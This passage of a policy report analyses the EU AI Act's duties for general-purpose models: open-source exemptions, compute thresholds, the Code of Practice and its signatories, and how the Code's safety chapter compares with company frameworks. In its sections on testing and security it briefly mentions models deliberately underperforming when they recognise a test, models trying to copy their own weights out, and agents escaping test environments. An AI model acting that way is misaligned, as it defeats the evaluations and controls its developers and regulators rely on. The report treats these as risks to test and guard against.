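| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | No | Yes |

Under Article 55, a provider has to propose its own way of reducing the risks, either by following the Code or by showing the Commission other adequate means. The article does not set a capability level at which a company must stop training or withhold a model. Company frameworks also let the developer choose how to reduce risks, but under Article 55 the Commission can reject the provider's choice.

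### Open-source models

Many models that their developers call "open" do not qualify for the exemption in the table. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission rules out licences that limit use to research or require extra permission once a product has a certain number of users. It accepts proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

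The provider cannot charge for the model either. It may sell optional support, but it loses the exemption if people can access the model only through its own paid service or a free website with paid advertising.

The Commission justifies the exemption partly on the grounds that publication brings transparency. But published weights reveal little about the training data, so the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

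The exemption does not cover the stricter tier, so a company that published the weights of the 200-billion-parameter model above would have every duty in the last column. Some of these duties would be harder for it to fulfil than for a company that sells access through its own servers, because it could not recall or correct copies that others had downloaded.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

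A Spanish company that adapts someone else's model normally does not become the provider of a new one. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for the modification at a third of the computation used to train the original. For the 200-billion-parameter model, the modification would have to use more than 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Developers often keep the amount of compute used in training secret. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² for an ordinary one.

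A company whose changes to an ordinary model pass the threshold has to document only those changes and the data it added. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified version is presumed to be one too, and the company must notify the Commission and meet all the duties in Article 55. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently large enough to pass the threshold.

The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's training computation because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. But computation is a weak guide to how dangerous a modification is. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can take a tiny fraction of the computation used in the original training, and it may matter more for safety than a large project to improve the model's Catalan. The guidelines call the one-third threshold "indicative" and say the underlying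 test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That leaves the Commission some room to act on a small but dangerous change, although a company that had relied on the threshold would have reasonable grounds to object.

### Models released before August 2025

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 comply. They do not have to retrain an older model if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify the gaps in compliance. The duties applied immediately to newer models.

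Which models count as old can be hard to determine. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it applies the 2027 deadline to the whole lifecycle. An update released in 2026 could therefore keep the 2027 deadline if it came from a training run whose first product was on sale before August 2025. The version number alone would not determine which deadline applies. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out which of their models the transition covers and to document their reasoning.

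### Models inside the company

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. Even so, the duties on providers of systemic-risk models can apply before release. These providers must address risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models, as quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. They may also have to notify the Commission before training starts.

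If a company intends to sell a model in Europe, the European Commission counts the model's life from the start of the main training run. It expects the provider to assess risks continuously from then on, with more thorough checks before important decisions. The Commission's guidelines encourage informal cooperation during training, and the Commission reports that the AI Office has received information from providers and held technical discussions with them since 2025.

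A model that the company uses but never sells is harder to classify. The exemption for non-essential internal processes would probably not cover a private model that screens a public chatbot's answers for dangerous content, because the chatbot depends on that screening.

If the model instead designs experiments and writes code for the company's next generation of models, the company could call this research. The AI Office could reply that the company's products depend on the work, and that systemic-risk models do not qualify for the exemption anyway.

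The events of 2026 support the broader reading, because duties that began only at release would come too late to address agents that escape from test environments or the risks of internal use that Apollo Research describes.

The Act's structure supports the narrower reading. A company becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market, so one that abandons a model before release may never have become its provider. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The AI Office has a strong case when a company later sells the same model in Europe, but a much weaker one against an American company that keeps a model in the United States purely for research, even if it is the company's most capable model.

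### Whether compute still measures risk

Compute is a convenient measure for regulators because a provider can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test, and because it reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability.

Some dangerous models may fall below the threshold for training computation. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation, and distillation lets a small model learn from a large one without the large one's training being counted in the small one's total. The European Commission accepts that a model below the state of the art may pose systemic risks because of its reach or its "scaffolding", the surrounding software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.

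Under the Commission's guidelines, only the amount of computation triggers the duty to notify. A small model with frontier capabilities would legally belong in the stricter tier, but its capabilities alone would not require the provider to report it. The AI Office would have to find the model on its own or wait for an alert from the Scientific Panel.

A growing number of models also exceed the compute threshold, including some that are much less capable than the leading models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months. The law defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the standard rises as they improve, but the threshold dates from 2023. Providers of weaker models can contest the classification, but the Commission has to decide each case and give reasons.

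Industry wants a higher compute threshold. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the proposed AI Omnibus failed to raise the "outdated compute threshold", as Euronews (2025) reported. France and Germany also pushed for an increase to reduce the burden on local companies, according to MLex. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has no such commercial interest and has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, was among the experts who favoured revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism.

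Simply raising the compute threshold is a problem because a model does not become safer when a competitor releases a stronger one. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon last year still can. The Act's moving standard has this problem, which OpenAI and Anthropic avoid for some capabilities by using fixed baselines. If the threshold rose to 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the 200-billion-parameter model would fall outside the presumption regardless of its capabilities, and the Commission would have to designate it individually.

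A higher compute threshold would make more sense if combined with tests for specific dangerous capabilities. The AI Office could then spend less time on large but unremarkable models and still identify smaller ones that need attention. Such tests would take longer to agree on than a new threshold, and providers could not run them before training, so an early compute trigger would still be useful.

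The Commission can amend the thresholds and add benchmarks without reopening the whole Act. Article 51 requires it to do so through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers in the law, when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. MLex reported that the Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules and planned to brief the member states at an AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025. By April 2026 it had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. The AI Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, left the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

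## The Code of Practice and what signing it changes

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out a detailed method for assessing and reducing systemic risks, which the four points of Article 55 do not. Breaking the Code is not in itself a breach of the law. But a company that refuses to sign still has to satisfy the AI Office that its own methods are good enough, and the Office suggests that it compare them with the Code's.

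### What the Act requires of a code

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes the latest text of Article 56, which makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and facilitating codes of practice. The Office may invite model providers and national authorities to help draft them. Civil society groups, academics, independent experts and companies that build on the models may support the work.

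The AI Office and the AI Board must aim for a code that covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. For systemic-risk models, this includes identifying the types and sources of risk and setting out procedures for assessing and managing them in proportion to their severity and likelihood. The code should have specific objectives, with performance indicators where appropriate. Participants should report regularly to the AI Office on their actions and the results, though smaller companies can have lighter reporting.

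Article 56 also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. It would do this through an implementing act, a binding measure that sets out how to apply a law. Companies that disliked the drafts therefore had a reason to keep negotiating. The Commission still has this power if it finds a code inadequate.

### From first draft to endorsement

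Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The stakeholders included model providers, small companies, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society organisations. The thirteen independent experts chaired four working groups.

Drafts of the Code appeared on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025). In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs and vice-chairs asked for written feedback by 30 March, which gave participants less than three weeks to comment.

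The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025. The Commission published it on 10 July, more than two months late, as Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission* points out. That left companies about three weeks to read it before their legal duties began.

The final Code of Practice contains twelve commitments in three separately written chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security is for providers of systemic-risk models, although others may sign it for models they choose.

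The Commission and the AI Board both found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) describes the Commission's document as an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55.

Under the original Act, the AI Office and the Board assessed a code together. Under the AI Omnibus, the Commission now does so alone, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Spain has one representative on the Board, so its influence over any future assessment is now only advisory.

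### The legal effect of a signature

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) state, in almost the same words, that a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the ordinary duties and the systemic-risk duties, respectively, until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with one receives a "presumption of conformity" for the duties the standard covers, meaning that it counts as compliant with them unless the authority can show otherwise.

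A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

Some law firms overstated the Code's legal force. UGGC Avocats (2025) wrote that signing should give companies "a presumption of compliance", but the Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) stated that the Code had "general validity" through its endorsement. At the time, the Act allowed the Commission to give a code general validity only by an implementing act, but the endorsement was an opinion.

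Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025), which was closer to the text, told clients that following the Code is not in itself conclusive evidence of compliance.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed most of the remaining doubt. It deleted the power to grant codes of practice general validity, and its recital 41 confirms that the codes do not give the presumption of conformity.

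Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, although the Omnibus deleted the procedure for approving one. Read literally, this could leave signatories in the same position as providers that have not signed. The recital resolves this by confirming that providers should be able to rely on a code assessed as adequate. However, it cites Article 54(2), on representatives in the EU, when the legislators almost certainly meant Article 55(2).

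Much of what a signatory gains comes from the European Commission's enforcement policy. For companies that follow the Code, the Commission says it will focus on checking that they keep to it, and it promises them a lighter administrative burden and more trust. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

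A company can sign or withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign each updated version. If the Office made the Code much stricter, it would therefore risk losing some of the companies that had signed the old version.

### Who has signed

The Commission published the first list of 26 signatories on the day it endorsed the Code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By April 2026 it listed 28, plus xAI for one chapter. On 1 August 2026 it listed 21, again plus xAI. Eight companies were no longer listed, among them Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission gave no reason alongside the list. None of the eight was a frontier developer, so the change hardly affects the safety chapter.

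The list was the same on 9 September 2026, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025):

| Company | Transparency | Copyright | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER | Yes | Yes | Optional for companies without a systemic-risk model; not shown separately |
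| xAI | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No |

The first row is based on the assumption that those six companies, which all develop large models, signed the whole Code. The Commission names only xAI as having signed just one chapter.

Signatories also get a place on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. This gives them a say in what the Code's vaguer commitments mean in practice, which matters because most of the largest developers have signed. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission, 2026) says that most relevant providers of the most advanced models are implementing the Code.

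No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, as TechInformed noted, and none of the well-known ones had signed by September 2026. They are still subject to the AI Office's oversight. In late August the Office asked more than 30 companies for information, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among them. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), this group had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.

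### Why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code's publication, that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of international affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on implementation. He said he shared their fear that overreach would hold back frontier models in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on them.

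Kaplan's statement did not name any measure that went too far, so it is hard to test. His complaint about uncertainty is also an odd reason not to sign, because a company that does not sign knows less in advance about what the Commission will accept. The complaint makes more sense if Meta feared that signing would commit it to vague promises that the AI Office could later interpret strictly.

EU sources said companies were free to decide whether to sign the Code, TechInformed reported, but those that didn't would have to show other ways of meeting their obligations. The Commission also warned that non-signatories could face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about how they were complying.

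In July 2026, Meta did sign the provider section of the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026).

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign only the safety and security chapter. "xAI supports AI safety", it said in a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It accused the rest of the Code of "overreach".

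Article 56 of the Act allows a provider without systemic-risk models to limit its signature to the duties in Article 53 and leave out the safety chapter. xAI did the opposite, signing only the safety chapter, which is meant for systemic-risk models, and not the two meant for all providers. It still has the duties that those two chapters cover, and the Commission has said that it must show compliance with them through alternative adequate means.

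### Two developers and the same questions

Suppose two American developers, Alder and Birch, each sell a model in Spain that is well above the compute threshold. Alder has signed all three chapters of the Code, and Birch has signed none. The AI Office asks both companies how they stop thieves from copying their model's weights and how they know the model will not help an amateur make a biological weapon.

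Alder answers with two documents the Code requires. Its Safety and Security Framework describes how it manages systemic risks in general, and its Model Report covers this particular model. To answer the question about theft, Alder shows how it has carried out the safety chapter's cybersecurity commitment (Commitment 6). The AI Office then mainly has to check whether Alder kept its commitments.

Birch must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy Article 55. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. For instance, if Birch kept its weights on computers with no internet connection, it might omit some of the Code's network protections and explain why its weights would still be protected from theft. It could also submit its safety framework as evidence, but it would have to show that the framework covers each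 legal duty. If the framework promised to add safeguards when a model gives "significant" help to an amateur, the AI Office would probably ask how Birch measures that help.

| What the AI Office asks about | Alder, which signed | Birch, which did not |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The Code's Model Documentation Form | Its own documents, with at least the information the Act lists |
| Copyright | A policy that follows the copyright chapter | Its own policy, with an explanation of how it meets Article 53 |
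| Training content | A public summary on the AI Office's template | The same |
| Systemic risks | The Safety and Security Framework and the Model Report | A description of its measures and how they meet Article 55, for instance with a gap analysis |
| Later changes to the model | Updates under the Code | Probably more requests for details, and for access to test the model |

In return for the extra work, Birch can use methods the drafters never thought of, and it is not committed to procedures that may turn out to be useless. A company with good security and unusual technology might reasonably prefer that. Not signing would be a poor choice for a company that only wanted to do less, because Article 55 imposes the same duties whether or not a company signs.

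If Alder stops following part of the Code, the Commission can fine it for breaching the Act, but a broken commitment is not automatically a breach. Alder could still try to show that it met the legal duty in another way, which would put it in Birch's position on that point. Soon after the Code appeared, the AI Office said it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented it as acting in good faith. That allowance was meant for the period just after signing, so it is a weak excuse for a company that signed in the summer of 2025.

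The case is harder if Alder follows every security commitment and someone steals the weights anyway. Following a harmonised standard would give Alder a presumption of conformity. The Code gives no such presumption, so the Commission could still find that Alder's protection fell short of the "adequate level" in Article 55. But the Commission would have to explain why measures it had assessed as adequate in August 2025 were not adequate for Alder, and a court might well expect a good reason.

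### Whether the Code exceeds the Act

Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025) quotes the official position that the Code helps providers meet existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". Meta and xAI disagreed, and their best evidence is the copyright chapter.

According to UGGC Avocats, companies that sign the Code agree to reduce the risk that a model produces infringing content, name a contact person for rightsholders and set up a way to handle complaints, in addition to having the copyright policy that Article 53 requires. The Act mentions neither a contact person nor a complaints procedure. A company could reasonably include both in its copyright policy, but it could also write a lawful policy without them.

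The argument is weaker for safety. Article 56 calls for "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risks, so the legislators expected a code to be much more detailed than Article 55. A company that finds a particular procedure excessive can propose another.

In practice, though, that freedom is limited. Once the AI Office suggests a gap analysis, a company that hasn't signed the Code has to explain each difference between its own measures and the Code's. The Code becomes the normal way to comply, and the company must justify any other approach. Businesses have some grounds to say that this extends the law through a voluntary code. The Commission's best reply is that it needs a common point of comparison, and that the Act already puts the burden of proof on companies that use neither a code nor a standard.

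A year later, the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which gave the businesses that had wanted a pause part of what they asked for. The duties for models had already begun on time.

Civil society groups and some members of the European Parliament made the opposite complaint, that lobbying by large technology companies had weakened the Code. Their strongest evidence was the third draft, which listed risks to fundamental rights as ones for companies to consider, separate from the risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model had to assess. Several legislators who had worked on the Act protested to the Commission that the draft had made a legal requirement voluntary.

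The final version partly reversed this change. Signatories must consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but the Code requires them to assess only four risks in every case: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a company looks for risks to fundamental rights and decides that none is systemic, it does not have to assess them further, though the AI Office may question that decision.

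So the critics were right about the third draft and partly right about the final text. The drafts do not show that lobbying caused the change. Companies pressed for a lighter Code, but there was also a legal argument for a shorter list. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and even a much weaker model can discriminate against job applicants or expose private data. The counterargument is that the same definition expressly mentions fundamental rights, and one bias in a frontier model can spread to every product built on it.

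## How the Code's safety requirements compare with company frameworks

Much of the Code's Safety and Security chapter resembles company safety frameworks. Signatories look for dangerous capabilities, test for them, compare the results with thresholds and add safeguards. In its statement on signing, Anthropic wrote that the Code's frameworks "build upon" its own Responsible Scaling Policy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as a "minimum standard of practice" that might influence expectations outside Europe.

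The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces the chapter's ten commitments. Seven cover risk management, and the other three cover reports to the AI Office, serious incidents and record-keeping. The chairs and vice-chairs assumed when they drafted the text that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. This assumption helps explain why they demand "state-of-the-art" methods throughout, which in the Code means methods ahead of what providers already accept as best practice.

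### The framework document (Commitment 1)

A signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, follows it and keeps it up to date. The document has to explain:

- at which points in a model's life the company will run quick tests
- how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards each level of risk calls for
- when it expects its models to reach the next level
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead
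- who in the company is responsible for what
- how it will change the document

Company frameworks already contained some of these requirements. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Anthropic's policy of May 2025 called for full testing after six months of fine-tuning or a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training that counts better methods as well as computing power. The forecasts are particularly useful to a regulator because they show the AI Office in advance which dangerous capabilities a company expects and how soon. A signatory may give a range of dates or probabilities, but it has to state its assumptions.

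The company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before release. Since that notification can come before the main training run, a new developer's framework may be due before there is a model to test.

At least once a year after releasing a model, the signatory must review whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed it. The review must happen sooner if, for example, a serious incident or near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. It must record every departure from the framework and the reason for it. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar when it admitted finishing a round of tests three days late. But the Code only requires companies to send the AI Office the framework and its updates, so the Office may have to ask for the review.

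A signatory can still rewrite its framework without anyone's permission. But it must explain what it changed and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the new version. The new text must be at least state of the art, which gives the Office some basis to object if a company deletes a safeguard.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a SaferAI study of twelve companies, found that some commitments in the voluntary frameworks had weakened over time without a clear justification. The median company scored 18% overall. The study's standard was stricter than the Code in places, and it did not test compliance with the Code, but many of its criteria overlap with the Code's requirements.

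### The risks a signatory must look for (Commitment 2)

Every signatory with a systemic-risk model has to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes an attack or accident much easier to bring about, or much more harmful
- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- cyber offence: the model enables large and sophisticated attacks, for instance by finding vulnerabilities and writing the code to exploit them
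- harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The signatory must also look for systemic risks that are not on this list. It starts with the five types of risk in the Act's definition of systemic risk, which include risks to public health and to fundamental rights. It then identifies candidate risks of these types and studies what could cause each one. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health, concentration of power and "non-human welfare". A candidate counts as a systemic risk only if it also meets the rest of the Act's definition.

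The company then writes scenarios for every risk it has identified. A cyber scenario might describe a criminal group that buys a stolen password and uses the model to move through a hospital's network until it can shut down the patient records. Testers use the scenario to decide what to look for. Here, they would need to know whether the model can keep working inside an unfamiliar network, which a quiz about computer security would not show.

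Most company frameworks cover fewer risks than the Code. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that they focus mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, although some developers consider others. In July 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyber offence or manipulation. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework three months before the Code made it compulsory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

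The wider search is also new for many companies. Stelling and colleagues gave most of the companies they assessed close to zero for committing to identify previously unknown risks, because the companies' frameworks start from fixed categories. A fixed list is easier to test against and lets a company spend more effort on each item, but it doesn't cover dangers that nobody had thought of when the company wrote it.

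### Analysing the risks (Commitment 3)

For the analysis, the signatory has to test the model and gather information that does not depend on it, such as records of past incidents, expert opinion and the capabilities of competing models. It works out the steps by which harm could occur, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and keeps monitoring the model after release.

The Code's testing rules are meant to prevent a false sense of safety. A model can do badly in a test because the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools, or because it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Signatories must make both problems less likely. Their testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario being tested would be, and must test the model with the kinds of tools that future products are likely to give it. They also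 need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. For most risks, at least 20 business days is a suitable period under the Code for designing, running and analysing the tests.

OpenAI runs automated tests first, and its Safety Advisory Group can then call for a deeper investigation by experts or outsiders. Anthropic judges all the evidence together and sets no pass mark. Either approach can satisfy the Code if the work is rigorous enough. The main difference between the Code and the company frameworks is that the Code requires signatories to be able to show the AI Office how they reached their results.

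The duty to estimate probability and severity is less demanding than it sounds, because a company may either use numbers, such as a percentage range multiplied by an amount of damage in euros, or just call a risk "moderate". Two companies could therefore both report a "moderate" risk and mean very different things.

A practical reason for accepting rough estimates is that requiring companies to use the state of the art cannot produce a reliable probability if nobody knows how to calculate one. In the SaferAI study, companies had the least to learn from each other about risk analysis and evaluation. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 39% in that area, compared with 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that methods for risk analysis and evaluation may not exist yet, whereas companies can take governance practices from older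 industries.

A signatory can do less work on a model that is no more dangerous than one already known to be safe. The new model must not score materially higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, and the company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. A model released before the Code can serve as the comparison without having gone through the whole process, as long as the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This rule saves effort on small updates, but any mistake in judging the older model carries over to the new one.

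### Deciding what is acceptable (Commitment 4)

The Code requires signatories to keep systemic risks "acceptable" but does not say how much risk is acceptable. Each company writes its own criteria. For the four compulsory risks, these must include measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the company has decided in advance what would count as more dangerous. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers would be unsuitable.

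The company has to justify how its tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, at an acceptable level. It must also allow a safety margin for errors in testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail.

Suppose a company's cyber tier starts when a model can complete half of a set of realistic attack exercises, and its new model completes 42%. If better tools have usually added about ten percentage points in the months after release, the model could soon complete about 52%. With a proper safety margin, the company would treat the tier as already reached or explain why a similar improvement was unlikely.

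Some developers did this before the Code. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for cyber capabilities, the company tested more often and brought its safeguards forward, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when the company could not rule out that they had.

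The Code is stricter than company frameworks about what must happen after a risk assessment. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must first take measures to make them acceptable, which can include restricting, delaying or recalling the model. The signatory then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

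The Code has no clause that makes safeguards or delays depend on what competitors do, unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's current policy. In this respect, it resembles the promise that developers made in Seoul and the unconditional pledge that Anthropic dropped in February 2026.

A company's criteria could still allow competitors' models to influence the decision. A signatory might argue that its model adds little risk because criminals can already use a rival's. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. The argument has some merit when the signatory's model is clearly weaker than one anyone can download. It is much less convincing when two companies have models of similar strength, because each could point to the other. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to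 assess the risks from their own models, so the AI Office would have good grounds to reject the argument when the models are similar.

### Safeguards and security (Commitments 5 and 6)

Commitment 5 requires safety measures that keep working when people try to get around them. The Code lists possible measures, such as filtering training data, screening requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and giving access to vetted users first. None of these is compulsory, and each signatory chooses measures that suit its model and its distribution plans.

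The Code adds little detail on safeguards to the better company frameworks. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections already combined several of these measures and included attempts to break them. The Code does add a requirement that the framework describe which safeguards the company would need at each tier.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had published about their safety frameworks with the Code's measures. It did not test whether any safeguard worked. Anthropic's requirements were fairly complete but described general outcomes rather than procedures an outsider could measure. OpenAI gave illustrative examples of safeguards. Meta listed some possible measures and left the choice for later. xAI described filters and safety training that did not correspond to its thresholds, which would be a problem because it had signed the Code's safety chapter. The institute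 found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

Security is the most specific part of the chapter. Under Commitment 6, each signatory sets a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its defences should withstand. These must include outside attackers who are not working for a state. The Code describes them as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with substantial hacking infrastructure but no initial access to the company.

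The Code's goal must also cover insiders, including employees, industrial spies who get hired, and AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company. A company's existing framework might not fully cover them. For example, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, so it would need further protection to meet the goal.

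An appendix describes the defences in more detail than the Code usually gives. A signatory must keep a register of every device that stores unreleased model weights, encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security, and review access permissions at least every six months. It must also run background checks on people who could read or alter the weights, and isolate models in controlled environments to prevent them from escaping. A signatory may replace a listed defence with another that achieves the same aim.

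OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's general frameworks were less specific about security. Google DeepMind referred to security levels from the research organisation RAND but did not list the measures behind them, because it expected those measures to change a lot. That concern is reasonable for a document that may last for years. The Code addresses it by fixing the purpose of each defence and letting companies change the method, which also gives the AI Office something definite to check.

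Security may need this extra attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies did worst on protecting model weights. The security duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. The duty also ends once the company publishes a model's weights.

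### Who is responsible inside the company (Commitment 8)

Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to assign four kinds of responsibility. The Code also describes an arrangement that a company can adopt to be presumed to meet the measure, as long as the arrangement suits its risks:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risks | A committee of the board, or an independent council |
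| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the risk owners, and carrying out assessments | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board or council whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

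Separating these roles matters most when a release is urgent. The head of products may be responsible for a new model's cyber risk and also want to launch it that week. The chief risk officer, who is not responsible for the launch, can challenge the risk assessment, and internal audit can tell the board if the challenge was ignored. But the Code leaves the release decision to the company and does not give the risk officer a veto.

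The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, explains how to read these rules. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where the Commission considers clarification most needed. It interprets the measure's wording, purpose and surrounding law, and compares the four roles with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It also applies two general principles of EU law: proportionality, and the principle that a rule should have a practical effect. It then sets out priorities for companies and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

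Measure 8.2 requires companies to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company could assign all four roles clearly and still fail this measure if its risk team had no computing power for its tests. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture, for example one in which employees know how to report concerns and do not suffer for doing so.

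Most company frameworks fell furthest short on governance. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25%, while the others had documented nothing comparable. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest existing equivalent to the Code's chief risk officer. The officer would fit the Code's model arrangement only if they did not also run research or product development. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a similar advisory role, but the Code's arrangement calls for a named executive as well as a group.

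### The documents side by side

The table compares the Code with Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | The four compulsory risks, and any other systemic risk the signatory identifies |
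| Who sets the thresholds | Anthropic | OpenAI | The signatory, which must justify them to the AI Office |
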